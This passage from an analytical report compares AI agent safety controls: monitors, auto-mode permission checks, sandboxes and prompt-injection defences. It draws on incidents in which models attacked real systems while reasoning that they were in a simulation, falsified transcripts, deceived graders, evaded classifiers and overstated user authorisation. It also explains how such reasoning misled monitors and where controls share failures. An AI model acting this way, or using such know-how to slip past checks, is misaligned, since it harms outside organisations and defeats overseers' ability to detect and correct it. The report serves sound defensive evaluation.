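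Anthropic treats these results alone as inconclusive, and they would be a weak basis for blocking an action. The tools can't yet reliably tell a model that suppresses a doubt from one that has only detected the features of a real website.

All experiments of this kind are less informative when models can tell they are being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from theirs because it suspected a simulation too often. Investigators also cannot assume the records are accurate, since Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

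### Which monitors would have caught the attacks

An operator can stop an attack without fully knowing what the model believes. Anthropic therefore ran several of its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth to see which monitors would have raised an alarm.

| Check | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: share of actions it would have blocked | 66% | 7% | 55% |
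| Offline monitor that reads the model's reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident, once the model had written about the harm | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Same monitor without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% | Flagged nothing | Not reported |

The new live blocking monitors, which are not in the table, caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic says they detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, then block the action, end the task and alert a person. Their advantage is that unexpected internet access is a violation whatever the model thinks it is doing. But Anthropic built them after the July incidents to detect this kind of behaviour, so their success on those incidents is unsurprising.

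Anthropic's classifiers against hacking would also have stopped all three runs. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. They would stop a legitimate test in the same way, so testers switch them off.

Auto mode would have stopped two of the three. In a limited number of reruns, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a simple variation, which auto mode also blocked. Anthropic saw no sophisticated attempts to defeat the check. Repeated blocks would soon have reached auto mode's limit on refusals and brought in the user. Once blocked, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information.

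The research model's actions looked much like an ordinary hacking exercise, and auto mode had instructions not to block activity that such an exercise calls for. Anthropic thinks this may explain the 7%. Comparing actions with the task is difficult when the task is to attack something and the only thing wrong is the target. A list of permitted targets would have made the comparison much easier.

The offline monitor reads transcripts after the event, and Anthropic designed it mainly to catch sabotage. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody could be harmed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about half the actions. This result supports the decision to withhold the agent's prose from auto mode's classifier.

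Removing the reasoning would have been a mistake in the research model's case. The monitor raised a flag only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it, and the actions alone might not have revealed the harm. The obvious answer is to run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm, although this means more false alarms. Anthropic is working to make its offline monitoring harder to mislead, and in the meantime has added a separate classifier for incidents like these.

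The developer with the failing test could run into a milder form of the same problem. An agent trying to reset a database may confidently explain why the database must be a disposable copy, and a checker that reads the explanation may accept it. The checker is less likely to be swayed if it receives only the command, the developer's request and a note of which databases are live.

OpenAI reports better results from reading a model's reasoning. It estimates that chain-of-thought monitoring would have given staff more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face break-in. This may have been easier because the models' reasoning was "highly explicit" about attempts to deceive the automated grader. Mythos 5, by contrast, gave the monitor a reason to think that nothing was wrong. Chain-of-thought monitoring can evidently work very well when a model's reasoning openly describes what it is doing, but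 it does much worse when the reasoning makes the same conduct seem acceptable.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also ran auto-review on a set of runs from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Auto-review does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning, so this result agrees with Anthropic's finding that actions can be enough. However, both companies were testing their monitors on attacks they had already studied. OpenAI says hindsight helped it search for this sort of behaviour, and an operator facing a new kind of incident would not have that help.

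OpenAI reports that its production setup can cut attacks on outside systems more than 100-fold. It attributes the drop to the harness and system prompt of ChatGPT in one passage of its report and to those of Codex in another, so it is unclear which setup produced the figure. OpenAI also writes that the tendency "can drop" this far, which suggests that the figure is the best case.

If the figure is even roughly right, the model's tendency to attack depends heavily on the software and instructions around it. These prompts encourage the model to stay within bounds, and the experiment can't show whether they changed its goals or only clarified the limits. That distinction may not matter to an operator who only wants fewer attacks. But a low rate measured with one prompt and harness may not hold for the same model with others, so operators who write their own would have to measure the rate again.

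These monitors may also become less dependable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-deployment tests, that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. A monitor that caught misbehavior in this summer's models therefore needs retesting on each new model.

### What pre-release audits missed

Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5 had given a faint sign that something was getting worse, but no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. The first version's training included some early exercises meant to teach it to accept failure. In one, the model faced a legitimate obstacle and earned a reward only if it did not try to get around it. Anthropic left these exercises out of the second version's training because it was unsure of their quality and had weak evidence that they made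 the model lazy.

The second version did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic expected between training runs. Employees also found this version much more usable, so it became Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. A later experiment supports this. A version trained with more such exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

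Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so its tests could hardly have settled the choice between the two versions. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, tested what Mythos 5 could do before its release, including on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but did not measure whether the model would attack a stranger's systems to finish a task.

Since then, Anthropic has built simulated versions of the summer's incidents and made them a standard part of its audits. In a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the auditing program actively tries to draw out bad behaviour. The comparison between models should be more reliable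 than any single rate.

Even the comparison between models depends on the scenario. In ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could not finish without probing or crossing a sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70%, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's summary that Mythos 5 did worst in every replication. These results also qualify Anthropic's view that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. Coding agents do encounter impossible tasks, although nobody knows how often they encounter tasks like these.

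A third scenario copied parts of the Hugging Face attack in simplified form. None of the eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. So the audit can evidently detect a model with a strong tendency to attack in this way. A score of zero is less informative, because Mythos 5 scored zero here but had attacked real systems in two other organisations' tests.

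Anthropic could not identify a single cause in training. One plausible contributor is that many of its training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation, and it was in fact in one each time. Auditors who test a model in a simulation have trouble telling this habit from a willingness to harm real people.

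Anthropic is adding tests that run for thousands of turns, involve several agents or cannot be solved, but acknowledges that no set of tests will cover every situation. Such audits are most useful for comparing versions of a model on failures that someone has already thought of. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) therefore says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

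Outside investigators may still revise the account. METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from beyond the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. METR had published no findings by early December 2026. In October, METR staff published a separate review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review.

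AISI is also giving METR the transcripts of its own incident. Until METR reports, the only detailed explanation of why Claude attacked in the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which trained it. Järviniemi and colleagues independently support one part of that explanation, the gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did. However, they studied a different attack and worked closely with Anthropic.

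## Error rates, costs and the effect of combining both

To judge how well a control will work in ordinary use, an operator needs its miss rate (the share of harmful actions it lets through), its false-block rate (the share of harmless actions it stops), and some idea of how much time and useful work will be lost by using it. Investigations of a few attacks can't establish how often a control will fail. Most of the published rates come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the products they measured. Two outside teams tested some of the same products on harder cases, and the products did much worse.

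### What people approve

In Anthropic's usage data, users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, rising to 97% by August 2026. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for that, because most prompts are for safe commands. If one prompt in a thousand were for a harmful action, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of them.

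Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the research company replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Real developers may block more, but they would have to block dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match auto mode.

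A sandbox makes most permission prompts unnecessary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut them by 84% in the company's internal use. At that rate, a session that would have had 50 prompts would have eight. The 84% is a drop in interruptions, so it doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented. Fewer prompts may also keep people more alert, but even at the start of a session the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

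Users also avoid prompts in riskier ways. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and many of these rules allowed a general interpreter such as Python. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Without an automatic check, even an imperfect one, these users would realistically have no check on the commands they allow.

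### How often the automatic check is wrong

Auto mode's best-known error rates, 17% for misses and 0.4% for false blocks, come from separate sets of data. To measure misses, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Auto mode let through 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. To measure false blocks, Anthropic ran auto mode's check on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its staff. The check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

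Developers can partly choose how to trade missed overeager actions against false blocks. Auto mode's quick first stage, used alone, would have missed only 6.6% of overeager actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The slower second stage removed most of the false blocks but let more of the overeager actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. For instance, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which does not authorize overwriting the project's history.

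Anthropic has since improved the check with help from Apollo Research, a safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the rate for real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

It also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. People who choose auto mode may do different work, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

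The outside tests used a benchmark of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling computing jobs and deleting old files. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on it soon after auto mode's release. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The table gives the results for auto mode.

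| Test | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real overeager actions and staff traffic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic: artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Anthropic: dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous jobs, actions the check judged | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues: ambiguous jobs, later version | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
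| Yang and colleagues: similar actions, with the limits spelled out | 8% of 24 | 2% |

Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because the work was so different. In a typical case from Yang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying that only the user's own files may be deleted. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the check approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in their study, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The checks could hardly have enforced rules they had not been given, though they could have prompted the user for clarification.

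A stronger checking model did not solve this. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever the second stage called it, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of harmless actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

Adding one sentence to the request, stating whose files the agent could touch and in which environment, worked much better and cut both kinds of error in all three products. When the agents received the sentence at the start, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, and Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of jobs, up from 25%. Yang and colleagues took these sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which would not be true of sentences written by busy developers.

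These rates now matter to more people because, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by 12 November.

### Ten harmful actions in ten thousand

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Suppose also that auto mode's rates of 17% and 0.4% apply to this work, although they came from different data.

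```
harmful actions stopped          10 × 0.83      =  8.3
harmful actions missed           10 × 0.17      =  1.7
harmless actions blocked      9,990 × 0.004     ≈  40
blocks that are correct          8.3 / 48.3     ≈  17%
```

The check rarely blocks a harmless action, but harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that only about one block in six is correct. With one harmful action in 10,000, about one block in 49 would be correct. With 100 harmful actions in 10,000, two in three would be. An operator who judged the check by how often its blocks seemed justified might switch it off, although it had stopped most of the harm. The 40 false blocks are a fairly minor disruption, since Anthropic finds that the agent usually needs only one retry after a false block.

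Now add a sandbox that would stop 8 of the 10 harmful actions by itself. This number is also an assumption. What remains depends on how many of the check's misses the sandbox misses too:

```
harmful actions left = 1.7 × q

q = share of the check's misses that also get past the sandbox
```

If the two controls fail independently, q is 0.2 and about 0.34 harmful actions remain. If the sandbox misses everything the check misses, q is 1 and all 1.7 remain, so the sandbox adds nothing. The sandbox's overall success rate doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

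The tester study gives an example of such an overlap, though between auto mode and a person. Auto mode let through 116 dangerous commands. If people's failures had been independent of auto mode's, the testers should have caught about 16 of these, but they caught six. A tired person is therefore an even weaker backup for auto mode than the 13.6% catch rate suggests.

A model may also allow an action once and block it the next time, whereas a sandbox that lets an agent read a file will do so every time. For a sandbox, "8 of 10" therefore means that it consistently stops eight of the ten actions, not that it has an 80% chance of stopping each one.

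### When an attacker keeps trying

An attacker who can plant instructions in many web pages or files gets many attempts at prompt injection. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 9.5%. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, also start at 0.1% but reach only 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. This is surprising at first, because an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than one whose attempts are independent.

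Rounding could explain the whole gap. A true rate of 0.057% would round to 0.1%, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would have about a 5.5% chance of at least one success.

Differences between targets probably matter too. Suppose attacks succeed on 1% of attempts in one test scenario out of ten and never succeed in the others. The average success rate is 0.1%, but 100 attempts at each scenario succeed in only 6.3% of scenarios, because most attempts are made where none can work. Results for an older model fit this explanation. The Decoder reports that Gray Swan's attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% after ten and 99% after 100, a difference too large to be due to rounding.

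An operator therefore needs to know the attack success rate for the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate after 15 attempts of 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. More capable models are not always more resistant. In a separate test without safeguards, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against the less capable Sonnet 5.

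An automatic check adds protection. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% of attempts succeeded with Codex's auto-review, compared with 19% with full access. OpenAI's reviewer had denied 99.3% of artificial prompt-injection cases in the company's own tests. The difference between OpenAI's result and Trajectory's may come partly from the browser tasks in Trajectory's evaluation, where OpenAI's models did worse. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

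The zero for auto mode also needs some caution. The testers tried 72 scenarios ten times each and did not tune their attacks against auto mode. Johann Rehberger's attack, which targeted auto mode, usually worked.

A correctly enforced network rule blocks the hundredth request as reliably as the first. But if one attempt reveals a flaw in the proxy, the attacker can keep exploiting that flaw until someone fixes it.

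### Costs that the error rates leave out

A false-block rate counts refusals, but a control can also make an agent less useful by removing a necessary permission before the task begins. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that choose an agent's permissions before each task. RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained for this job, removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku, given a few examples, did so in 11%. RoBERTa-large could reach a lower level of remaining risk, but an operator who chose it for that reason would have more failed tasks.

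Automatic checks and isolation both take time. A check adds a model call before an action can run, though auto mode's quick first stage limits the delay. The check also uses extra tokens, but Anthropic has stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for them. Isolation adds delays too, such as gVisor's slow handling of many files. But waiting for human approval usually takes longer. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with auto-review than with manual approval. Anthropic finds that auto mode users in business accounts ship about 25% more code changes. This is weaker evidence of a benefit, because the most productive teams may have adopted auto mode first.

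Sandboxes need more setup and maintenance than a check with good defaults. Anthropic calls its sandbox "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs network or host access breaks the isolation. In its documentation, Anthropic also asks Linux users to install separate programs for file isolation and network traffic. If this work takes too long, a developer may run the agent without the sandbox and get none of the protection measured in tests.

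Isolation can also hide an agent from security software, as when Claude Cowork's virtual machine kept companies' endpoint detection and response (EDR) software from seeing the agent. The calculation for the 10 harmful actions leaves out this drawback. If EDR would have caught an action that both the check and the sandbox miss, hiding the agent lets that action go undetected. Anthropic advises others who build such products to plan for this objection early.

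### Combining the two

The operator can put a boundary around the agent and also check actions inside it, use the check only when the agent asks to cross the boundary, or rely on the check alone. With the assumed numbers above, these arrangements leave quite different amounts of harm:

| Arrangement | Harmful actions left out of 10 | Errors with no backup |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary, with judgment inside it | 0.34 if failures are independent, up to 1.7 | Harm that both controls allow |
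| Judgment only on requests to widen access | About 2.8 | Everything harmful inside the boundary, and every wrongly approved request |
| Judgment alone | 1.7 | Every miss |

With a boundary and a check inside it, a harmful action has to get past both. Claude Code's sandbox and auto mode can work together like this, but both allow edits inside the project folder. Ji and colleagues found that such edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something, and auto mode never checked them. In the file-cleanup jobs, agents that couldn't find the usual command often edited the underlying records instead, and 92.9% of harmful actions got through. A sandbox that lets the agent write to the project folder would have allowed those edits too, so q is 1 for them. The same is true when an agent fixes a failing test by weakening the test.

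A malicious request from the user can cause another shared failure. In *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defenses, auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the user's message contained the instruction to make the call. The phishing prompt in Anthropic's exercise exploited the same trust in the user. Since Claude Code's default sandbox leaves the credential file readable, the network rule would be the main barrier.

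The agent can also link the two controls' failures by looking for ways around both. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 5 found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in under 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. In one case, a classifier wrongly blocked an early version of the model, which then worked out what had triggered the block and avoided it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes similarly rare cases, including some in which the model overstated what the user had authorized. An outside tester also observed Mythos 5.1 exploiting a sandbox flaw to read files it shouldn't have reached. Though rare, these cases are a reason not to assume that the two controls fail independently.

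Designers can reduce the overlap by giving each layer different evidence. Claude Code scans tool outputs for planted instructions, while auto mode's check never receives those outputs. An attack must then evade the scan and produce an action that appears to fit the user's request. An operator who uses one task description for both the sandbox settings and the check gets the benefit that Yang and colleagues found, but a mistake in that description will weaken both.

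Codex's auto-review, which mostly judges requests to leave the sandbox, denied only seven of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's illustrative count, so it could have wrongly blocked at most seven. The drawback of combining a boundary with a reviewer is that the harmful actions the reviewer misses add to those the boundary allows. Suppose 8 of the 10 harmful actions need to cross the boundary, the agent asks permission for each, and the reviewer denies 90.3%, the rate Trębacz and colleagues measured on artificial overeager actions. About 0.8 of those 8 would get out, and the 2 inside the boundary would run without review. With a boundary that allowed no exceptions, only those 2 would run.

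In the example, this arrangement leaves more harmful actions than judgment alone, but the 2 inside the boundary may matter less because they can damage only what it leaves open. The operator can reduce the harmful actions outside it by making some limits impossible to widen. That would help with a weakness that Yang and colleagues found in Codex. Even when the user's limits were spelled out, its reviewer approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorized, usually because it rated the effects as small or reversible.

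When a task needs the dangerous access itself, for example to change a live database, judgment is the only defense left. Anthropic says it designed auto mode for situations where environmental defenses are unavailable. Nothing else then catches the 1.7 misses, and on work as ambiguous as Ji and colleagues' jobs, a miss rate of 70% would leave seven misses. Stating exactly which records the agent may change is probably the easiest improvement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People may review better if they see a plan before the work starts, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, many of the rejected plans were probably just not what the user wanted.
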